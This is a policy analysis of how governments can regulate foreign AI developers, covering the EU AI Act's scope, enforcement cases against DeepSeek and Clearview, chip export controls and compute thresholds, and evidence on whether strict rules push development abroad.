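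Several passages in the Act suggest the opposite. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which Huxiu treats as a serious gap in the law. The Act also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. It exempts testing before a market launch, except testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face, though a regulator might argue that an escaped model met real-world conditions. The Commission had promised to explain what developers must do during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

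"Used for research" clearly describes an experimental model that engineers are studying, but it might also describe a model that works as a researcher, designing and training its successor. If it includes both, developers could keep their most capable models outside the Act for as long as they used them to build other models. The argument that the Act applies looks reasonable for a model that does daily work on commercial products, but weak for an experiment that engineers intend to discard.

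Incident reporting has the same uncertainty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

None of these arguments would help Europe much in regulating Lindgate once it has left, because it sells no European product that an internal model could be essential to. Its home government can regulate internal use much more directly. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to summarize for the state how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. According to Huxiu, Illinois's law also explicitly covers model development.

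### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. This is probably the closest Europe has come to testing a regulator's authority over an AI developer with no European office, although the order was about privacy rather than safety testing.

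The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, probably because of the authority's questions. People who had already installed the app could keep it, and the website still worked. The order did not affect the weights, which anyone could download, and in the same week Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 on their own cloud services. DeepSeek became less convenient for new users in Italy, but not hard to get.

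DeepSeek has cooperated with other authorities. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads in South Korea after the privacy regulator there raised concerns, and it resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. In June, Italy's competition authority opened a case because DeepSeek did not clearly warn users that its answers could be false. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek, which had denied operating in Italy, made binding commitments to give better warnings.

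The cost of meeting each demand may explain much of the difference. Adding an on-screen warning costs almost nothing, while keeping Italians' data out of China could mean rebuilding the service. Months of safety testing would be closer in cost to the data requirement. DeepSeek also wanted Korean and Italian users, which gave it a reason to negotiate.

### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including many of Europeans, and sells a search service that police can use to identify a person from a picture. Five European authorities have fined it for breaking data-protection law.

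| Country | Fine | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million | February 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million | May 2022 |
| Greece | €20 million | July 2022 |
| France | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order | October 2022 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if violations continued | September 2024 |

The four fines in euros total €90.5 million, or €95.7 million with the extra French penalty. No authority appears to have announced collecting any of the money. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable because the company had no customers or place of business in the EU. In practice it has been right so far, since American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

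European authorities have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch regulator considered holding the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. A conviction would matter mainly if the managers travelled to Europe.

Clearview could not ignore a court in its own country. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims against the company. The settlement gave the people in its database a 23% stake, worth an estimated $52 million, because Clearview did not have enough cash to pay them that amount.

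The British case has been mostly about whether the regulator had jurisdiction. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) imposed its fine, Clearview served only police and security bodies outside Britain and the EU. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, ruled for Clearview. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found the company's work to be within the law's territorial scope but outside its subject matter. The tribunal thought data-protection law should not interfere with what foreign governments do.

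The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), which it treated as an appeal about the reach of both EU and UK law. The judges held that the law covers a foreign company whose service helps others monitor the behaviour of people in Britain, and that a private company is not exempt just because its customers are foreign governments. The ICO won on three of its four grounds, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

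The ruling left the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* points out. On 19 December 2025 Clearview also received permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, the courts had not finally decided whether the ICO could impose it.

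If the Upper Tribunal's reasoning survives, it will help AI regulators argue that their laws cover foreign developers, but it won't help them collect fines. A broad law with weak enforcement may even burden the wrong companies, because cautious firms worry about rules that determined ones ignore. Slaughter and May (2026) warn that small AI providers outside Europe face an "open-ended risk" under the AI Act, since they may be unable to control where people use their systems' output.

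### Binding local companies instead

A government that cannot make a developer obey can regulate the local companies that deliver the developer's model. These companies have offices and bank accounts, so ordinary fines work. Each controls a different part of the model's use.

**App stores** can quickly remove a chatbot's app but have no control over its website or weights. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw the app. The Digital Services Act requires the two companies to consider such a notice, but they may disagree with it.

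Repositories can remove a model's weights, which makes the model harder to find. But people who already have a copy can share it elsewhere, and a repository in another country can keep it available.

Cloud companies may be the most useful to regulate. Running a leading open-weight model takes several expensive chips, so many businesses rent access to a hosted model instead. A rule for a few large cloud companies could cover all of those customers at once.

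There are many more **business users**, and they often don't know which model they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that authorities in Europe also worry about companies unknowingly adopting Chinese models inside other software.

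The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). This would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure costs companies little, and a regulator needs to know who uses a model before it can do anything else. But the plan aims to discourage the use of all Chinese models, so a well-tested model would get the same label as a carelessly developed one.

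Acting early is cheaper than removing a product later. The House committee compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress eventually set aside about $5 billion to replace that equipment. A model is usually easier to replace than a radio mast, though less so when a company has built many of its own programs around the model.

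The EU's AI Act requires importers and distributors of high-risk AI systems to check that the foreign provider has met its obligations, but it has no such requirement for general-purpose models. A cloud company in Frankfurt can offer a Chinese model to European businesses without asking whether its developer has met any of its obligations. EU law is stricter on physical products. Since 2021, many goods from outside the EU, such as toys and electrical equipment, have needed a company in the EU to be responsible for them, and the company that stores and ships them takes on that role if nobody else does.

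The EU could add a similar duty for cloud companies that host systemic-risk models, requiring them to check whether the developer has a representative and has submitted its evaluations. If not, the AI Office could test the model itself without the developer's consent, because published weights give evaluators far better access than an ordinary interface does. The tests could not show how the developer protected its computers or what data it used, but they could show whether the model helps with cyberattacks, which matters more to most people. If the model failed, cloud companies would have to stop offering it.

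Such a rule would protect businesses from carelessly made models and reduce the developer's influence and possibly its revenue. It would do very little to stop a criminal who wants a model for a cyberattack, because the criminal can download a copy and run it on private or rented machines abroad. Local duties are therefore a reasonable way to deal with ordinary unsafe products but a poor way to prevent deliberate misuse, which requires influencing the developer before it publishes the weights.

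### The first contested order

The best evidence would come from a case in which a developer with no European office, staff or revenue refuses to obey an AI Office order. The AI Office could ask the developer for its safety evaluations, fine it for not answering, and then order its model off the market. If the developer complied with the first request, that would be good for safety but would not show how well the fine or the market order works.

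Researchers should measure use as well as payment. Suppose that in the six months after the order, use of the model through European cloud companies fell by 80%, while downloads from European addresses fell by 10%. Both fell by 5% over the same period in Brazil, where the order did not apply. The order would have removed roughly three-quarters of cloud use but very little private use, even if the developer paid nothing.

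A court challenge would settle some of the legal questions. If the developer challenged the order in the EU's courts, judges could decide whether uploading weights to a public repository places a model on the European market. A determined developer might stay out of court, as Clearview largely has on the continent, and leave the question open. A cloud company that lost business because of the order would have a stronger reason to sue.

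Settling whether the Act covers internal models would take a different case, more likely against OpenAI than against a Chinese laboratory with no presence in Europe. The Commission could demand the evaluations of a model that OpenAI uses only for its own work, and OpenAI could refuse, arguing that the Act does not cover the model. Because OpenAI has European revenue to lose, the outcome would depend almost entirely on what the law means.

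## How much leverage chips and cloud computing give

Lindgate escaped the regulator's reach partly by training on chips from a third country. Few real developers could easily do that. Developers in Europe and Canada have no domestic alternative to American-designed chips, so the dispute is mostly about China. Without those chips, Chinese laboratories would probably fall further behind the leading American ones, but they could still train models large enough to come under the safety laws.

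Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the amount that one Nvidia H100 chip provides.

### Diverted and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but many have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

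Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, though courts have yet to test most of the allegations. The rest is an allowance for undiscovered diversion, which is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range, but the two estimates rely on some of the same research.

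These figures leave out chips that developers rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of those, they would get more computing power than all the diverted chips in Epoch AI's median estimate provide. The amount they actually rent is much less certain.

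Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, seems to have looked for chips in several places. In July a White House official alleged that it had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, according to Quartz (2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report about a contract for 32 of these servers, but Moonshot disputes the documents. According to *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (Tom's Hardware), the company also asked about data center capacity in Europe, mainly for running models.

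The November rule on remote access had an immediate effect. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia the same week, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip per hour, that money would have rented about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of how much rented chips matter, but it is a forecast, and a company that wants a rule relaxed has a reason to exaggerate the harm.

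### Chinese chips

In September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million).

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has relied heavily on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

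Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the buildings can supply to chips, and on Huawei's sales figures, which indicate which chips are probably inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

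Even 7% of Colossus 2's computing power is a lot. At 40% of their maximum speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under four days and California's 10^26 in about 36 days. A real training run would take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and the site has other customers. At a quarter of that speed, it would still pass California's threshold in less than five months.

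Refusing to sell chips can make it hard for Chinese laboratories to match the newest American models, but it can't stop them from building models of the size that first worried legislators.

### Running a model and training one

Running a model on slower chips is easier than training one on them, because running it doesn't require thousands of chips to exchange data constantly.

DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model already handles substantial live traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the system typically began to answer within 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds, helped by caching, which let the system reuse earlier work for most of the input.

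There is less evidence about training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. A cluster of that size would be fast enough in theory. The difficulty is supplying so many chips with data quickly enough that they don't sit idle.

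Running models on Huawei's chips also helps with training indirectly. If DeepSeek moves its customers to Huawei's hardware, it can use its Nvidia chips to train the next model. Developers also now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers, and much of that work is running the model.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. This could happen even if Huawei's total output stays small, because one laboratory needs only part of it.

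### Cheaper training and fixed thresholds

Developers can also reduce the number of chips they need, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

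Chinese developers also depend on American companies for distillation, because those companies can make their models harder to copy. Zhipu (Z.AI) had planned to release its next flagship model in November. The Business Times reports that the model is late partly because of American safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could delay it into 2027.

Better training methods reduce the need for chips even without distillation. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Their data end in 2023, so the example below uses a factor of three only as an illustration. The price of running a model has often fallen much faster (Gomes cites estimates of 9-fold to 900-fold a year), but it is a poor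 guide to the cost of training.

Suppose a developer in 2026 needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can carry out a certain type of cyberattack. The last column shows how long the training would take on 760 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed. That is about the most H100s a Chinese company can rent from a data centre without a licence under the November rule.

| Year | Operations needed | Above California's and New York's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? | Time on 760 H100s |
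|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | 16 years |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | 5 years |
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | 21 months |
| 2029 | 5.6 × 10^24 | No | No | 7 months |

New models with this ability fall below the American thresholds after one year and below the EU's after three. Ho and colleagues' margin of error for the halving time is wide, from 5 to 14 months. At those rates, such models would fall below the EU's threshold in one and a half to four and a half years.

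Fixed thresholds still catch the most advanced models, because leading developers keep using more computing power. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the amount they use has doubled about every six months. But the thresholds miss later models made with less computing power that have the same abilities that originally worried legislators.

Regulators could lower the thresholds every year, but the rules would then cover more and more harmless models. Ansari cites researchers who instead want to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. It would probably be better to use computing power only to decide which models to test first, and to base the heavier duties on the test results.

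The same trend makes chips already in China more useful. If the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a data centre that could train one such model in 2026 could train three in 2027 with the same chips.

### Refusing chips or supplying them on conditions

A licence condition works only if the buyer will get chips for complying. Moonshot's reported forecast roughly indicates how much safety work a government could ask for in return for chips.

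Suppose a laboratory releases a major model every six months with rented American chips and every twelve months without them. The United States offers to let it keep renting if it does safety work that adds two months to each release. The laboratory should accept, because it would then release every eight months instead of every twelve. In principle, it should accept any safety work that adds less than six months.

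Suppose Chinese chips improve enough that the laboratory could release every nine months without American chips. It would then reject any condition that added more than three months to its release cycle. If the United States refused to supply it at all, the laboratory would release every twelve months at first and would have no reason to do any safety work for Washington.

Refusal may also speed up improvement in Chinese chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say that tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Shan and Patel explain, for example, that DeepSeek and Huawei became partners because DeepSeek could not buy enough computing power and Huawei needed a leading laboratory to show that its chips worked. If DeepSeek had been able to buy all the Nvidia chips it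 wanted, its engineers would have had less reason to spend months writing software for Huawei's.

It is easy to overstate how much export restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the 2022 restrictions, and Huawei lacks memory and advanced manufacturing equipment more than it lacks customers. Selling chips with conditions attached would not remove the incentive to develop alternatives either, since any buyer that depends on a licence Washington can revoke will want one.

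The Chinese government might also forbid its companies to accept chips that come with American safety inspections. The United States agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies had to wait several months before they were allowed to order the chip, and then only for specific institutions and uses. Beijing wants its companies to have good chips, but it also wants them to buy Chinese ones. Inspections would probably make it even less keen on American chips.

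Supporters of refusal reply that delay is valuable even without a promise from the laboratory, which matters if nobody can check whether the laboratory keeps its promises. If a model that can find serious software flaws arrives six months later, companies have six more months to fix those flaws. Governments also get more time to write rules and train inspectors.

Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output this year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds that earlier generations of chips were used to train leading models for roughly four years. A laboratory that broke its promise six months after buying chips could therefore keep using them for another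 three and a half years.

That is a strong argument against selling chips in return for promises. It is weaker against renting them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Gomes suggests subsidising access to a monitored cloud service. This would keep more developers where auditors can see them, though the most determined would still leave.

The value of delay also depends on how American laboratories use it. If they spent the extra six months on safety work, refusal could make everyone safer. If they spent the time extending their lead, the main effect would be to delay Chinese models, which would arrive with no more testing than before.

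For developers outside China, conditional supply looks clearly better, because they have few other sources of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. But this advantage may not last. TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei was bringing its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad.

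### What anyone can check after a sale

Export controls depend on someone being able to find out where a chip went and who is using it. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

The simplest check is to count the chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found servers at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is a reason to ask where the other 50,000 or so are, but it doesn't prove that they went to China, since some could have been in storage or in transit.

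Trade statistics can show signs of larger-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much.

Location checks would let a seller monitor where chips are without visiting them. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can correctly respond to, and measures how long the response takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip that should be in Johor responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in Beijing. A slow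 response is less informative, because either distance or a busy network could have delayed it.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that can confirm a chip's location, which customers could choose to install. Because installation is optional, the software will mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners have nothing to hide. A government could require the software as a condition of new licences, but adding it to chips that have already disappeared would be much harder.

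Even a perfect location check would not show who was renting the chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses American computing power unless cloud companies identify their customers. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from usage data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

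A chip that securely counted its own operations would be more useful for enforcing a training threshold. Current chips have counters, but these are meant for finding faults and do little to prevent an owner from cheating. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Governments could rely on them from about 2032 at the earliest, and by then Chinese chips without such counters may be much more common.

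### What would settle the dispute

The November rule is a useful test of how much Chinese developers depend on rented chips. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so the effects should become clearer during that year. Researchers could compare Moonshot, which has relied on chips abroad, with DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei. If the time between releases grew by five months at Moonshot and two at DeepSeek, the three-month difference would be a first estimate of the rule's effect. Both companies also face stronger safeguards against distillation, so comparing them would remove some of that influence. The comparison would still cover only two companies, so researchers should also check whether the best Chinese open-weight models fall more than three or four months behind.

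Huawei's memory supply will show how long US leverage is likely to last. If Huawei's chip output using only Chinese memory rises well above 1% of Nvidia's before 2028, Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei was too low, and Washington has less time to bargain. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be even clearer evidence that the leverage is fading, especially if outsiders could confirm which chips the developer used.

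Neither result would show whether a laboratory would do safety work in exchange for chips. To find out, the United States would have to make an offer. For example, it could let one Chinese laboratory rent 5,000 chips in a monitored data centre for six months, on condition that independent experts test its next model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. At 40% of their maximum speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in that time, enough to be worth having but too little to change the balance between the two countries. If the laboratory refused, or the Chinese government forbade it to accept, the United States would lose very little by withholding chips. If the laboratory accepted and the experts got proper access to the model, refusing to supply any chips would be much harder to defend on safety grounds.

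## Whether strict rules push AI development to permissive countries

Developers often warn that strict rules will send AI work abroad. So far the companies that threatened to leave the EU or California have stayed, though several released products in Europe months late. The strongest evidence that a rule can keep AI development out of a country comes from British copyright law, which a company can avoid by training its models somewhere else. Research on climate policy suggests that existing factories rarely move but some new investment goes elsewhere.

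### How to measure leakage

A factory that moves abroad to escape a carbon price still pollutes, so climate economists measure this leakage. They usually define it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act to cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the UN's climate panel.

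Suppose that without a safety rule, companies would train 20 large models in a country next year and 30 abroad. With the rule, they would train 16 at home and 31 abroad. Training at home falls by four models and training abroad rises by one, so leakage is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. Companies would not train the other three models anywhere. Leakage can also be negative, if companies train fewer models abroad as well.

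This ratio can mislead when the rule is about safety. Unlike a carbon price, which is meant to reduce emissions, a safety floor is meant to change how companies build models, not how many they build. If one of the 20 models moves abroad, leakage is 100%, even though the rule still covers the other 19. Regulators should therefore also look at the share of all covered activity that moved, which is only 5% here.

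### Four kinds of departure

People who say that a rule is driving AI companies away may mean any of four things:

- A company moves its headquarters, much as a shipowner changes flag.
- It keeps its headquarters but trains its models abroad. London-based Stability AI says that all its training takes place outside the UK, according to Onward's *Permission to learn*, a paper from a think tank that wants looser copyright rules.
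- It withholds a product from the country, or releases it late.
- It changes nothing, but loses customers to a rival that doesn't follow the rule, as many people expected to happen to Anthropic after the American order of June 2026.

Different responses to a strict rule have very different effects on safety. If a company moves its headquarters, the country may lose tax revenue and jobs, but its residents still use the same models. If the company moves its training, inspectors find it harder to see how it builds its models. Withholding a product deprives residents of something useful, but it counts as leakage only if the company or someone else does more AI work abroad as a result. Losing customers to a less careful rival is probably the worst outcome for safety, because residents end up using the models that the rule was supposed to keep out.

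### When moving pays

A company gains by moving only if

*compliance cost avoided > cost of moving + profit from any market lost*

Suppose a European developer, like Lindgate, makes €150 million a year in profit from European customers and has a compliance cost of €40 million a year. Moving would cost it €100 million, or €20 million a year over five years.

| Rule and response | Cost avoided per year | Cost of moving per year | Profit lost per year | Result |
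|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule covers models trained in the EU; company moves and keeps selling there | €40 million | €20 million | 0 | Gains €20 million |
| Rule covers models sold in the EU; company moves and keeps selling there | 0 | €20 million | 0 | Loses €20 million |
| Rule covers models sold in the EU; company moves and stops selling there | €40 million | €20 million | €150 million | Loses €130 million |

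A rule tied to sales gives this company no reason to move, but it works less well for some others. A developer that earned only €10 million a year in Europe would save €30 million by giving up its European customers, without moving. Companies are therefore likely to withhold products from small markets more often than from large ones.

Distance can also make a rule easier to ignore. If the company moved its staff and money out of Europe but kept its European users, the rule would still apply. But if the company expected to lose only €10 million a year in fines and blocked sales, moving would cost €20 million and save €30 million a year.

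A rule tied to sales may not cover models that a company never sells, so a government might add a rule for any model developed on its territory. That would cover the unsold models of companies that stay, but it would again give companies a reason to move development abroad.

Published estimates of compliance costs are rough. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites figures for the EU AI Act of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and up to an extra 17% of development costs. Hardly any company would move abroad to save €400,000, but 17% of a €200 million project would be €34 million, which is more than the yearly cost of moving in this example.

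Companies can also avoid a rule without relocating. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the law didn't cover. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that AI companies will try comparable workarounds, but notes that there is little documentation of this so far.

### Carbon prices and factories

Economists call a country that attracts dirty industry through weak rules a "pollution haven". Models have generally predicted more of this movement, known as leakage, than researchers have found in practice. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that make companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Predicted leakage in 25 modelling studies ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. When they pooled studies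 of actual outcomes, they found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods or on the movement of emissions within companies.

In one within-company study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 under the EU's emissions trading system. Multinationals should be the quickest to shift production because they already have plants elsewhere. If the EU's carbon price had driven production abroad, Europe's share of emissions would have fallen more at regulated companies than at unregulated ones. The researchers found no sign of this and could rule out leakage above 14%. The regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe, possibly because they used cleaner technology in all their plants.

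This is reassuring, but differences in carbon prices were modest at the time, and the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits. The study also covered only shifts within companies, so it would have missed a European steelmaker losing customers to a foreign one.

Some trade studies do find such leakage. An OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, estimates that leakage offset about 13% of the emission cuts at cement and steel plants. Another, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Its median estimate is about 3%, but its mean is 14% because a few sectors and small open economies have much higher rates. *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, by Kanzig, Marenz and Olbert, found that emissions rose in African countries with closer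 business ties to European countries that tax carbon.

The evidence on investment is more worrying for AI. Chen and colleagues found that emissions trading significantly increased investment outside the regulated area, and some of the studies they reviewed found a stronger effect in industries with less fixed equipment. AI training may move abroad more easily than steel production, because a steelworks is very hard to relocate, while an AI developer can rent chips in another country for its next training run.

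Leakage also seems to depend on how far a company has to move its activity. In China's regional carbon-pricing trials, companies shifted emissions to sister companies outside the scheme even though the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne. If a single American state applied its AI rules based on where models are trained, it might similarly lose training work to neighbouring states, even if the rules cost little to follow.

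### The EU's carbon border charge

To counter carbon leakage, the EU charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers must buy certificates at the EU's carbon price, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. Suppose a company imports 1,000 tonnes of steel, each tonne of which caused two tonnes of emissions. If the EU price is €75 per tonne of emissions and the producer paid €20 per tonne at home, the full charge is 2,000 × €55, or €110,000.

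The charge took effect in January 2026, but importers don't buy their first certificates until February 2027, and the EU is phasing the charge in until 2034, so it is too early to measure how well it works. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about eight percentage points, which would still leave most of the 27% average leakage in place.

Wider participation helps more in those models. Covering an extra 10% of the world's emissions lowers predicted leakage by almost five percentage points. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

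A market-access condition for AI works much like a border charge, and neither removes the disadvantage that regulated companies can face in other markets. A European steelmaker that exports to Brazil still pays for its emissions in Europe, while its rivals in the Brazilian market may pay nothing.

### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison, since it applies to foreign digital companies that serve people in the EU. When it took effect in May 2018, some American newspapers blocked European readers, and more than 1,000 American news sites were still doing so that August. A newspaper in Ohio earns almost nothing from readers in Spain, so blocking them was cheaper than complying.

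The law also affected companies that stayed. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) found that European companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their computing by 15% after the law, relative to similar American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones.

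Those are large effects, but they don't show that the work moved abroad. Some of the stored data may have been useless, and some of the missing apps may have protected privacy poorly. The losses probably fell more heavily on small companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that a sample of more than 27,000 websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, while Google's relative share grew.

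Anu Bradford, whom *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites, accepts that such laws are costly, especially for smaller firms. But she attributes most of Europe's technology gap with America to other causes, such as shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU and signed the general-purpose AI code of practice. Meta warned in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over data transfers, but it also stayed.

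In August 2024 OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that it would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which is less strict, later became law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

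These threats may not all have been empty. Legislators changed the AI Act before they passed it, and SB 1047 never became law, so nobody knows what the companies would have done under the versions they objected to. A threat can also succeed without any company leaving, if it leads lawmakers to weaken or drop a rule.

Companies sometimes carry out such threats when they have little to lose. Meta said it would block news in Canada if it had to pay publishers for it, and it blocked news there in August 2023. Google made a similar threat but agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News matters more to a search engine than to Facebook, so the relocation inequality would predict roughly this result.

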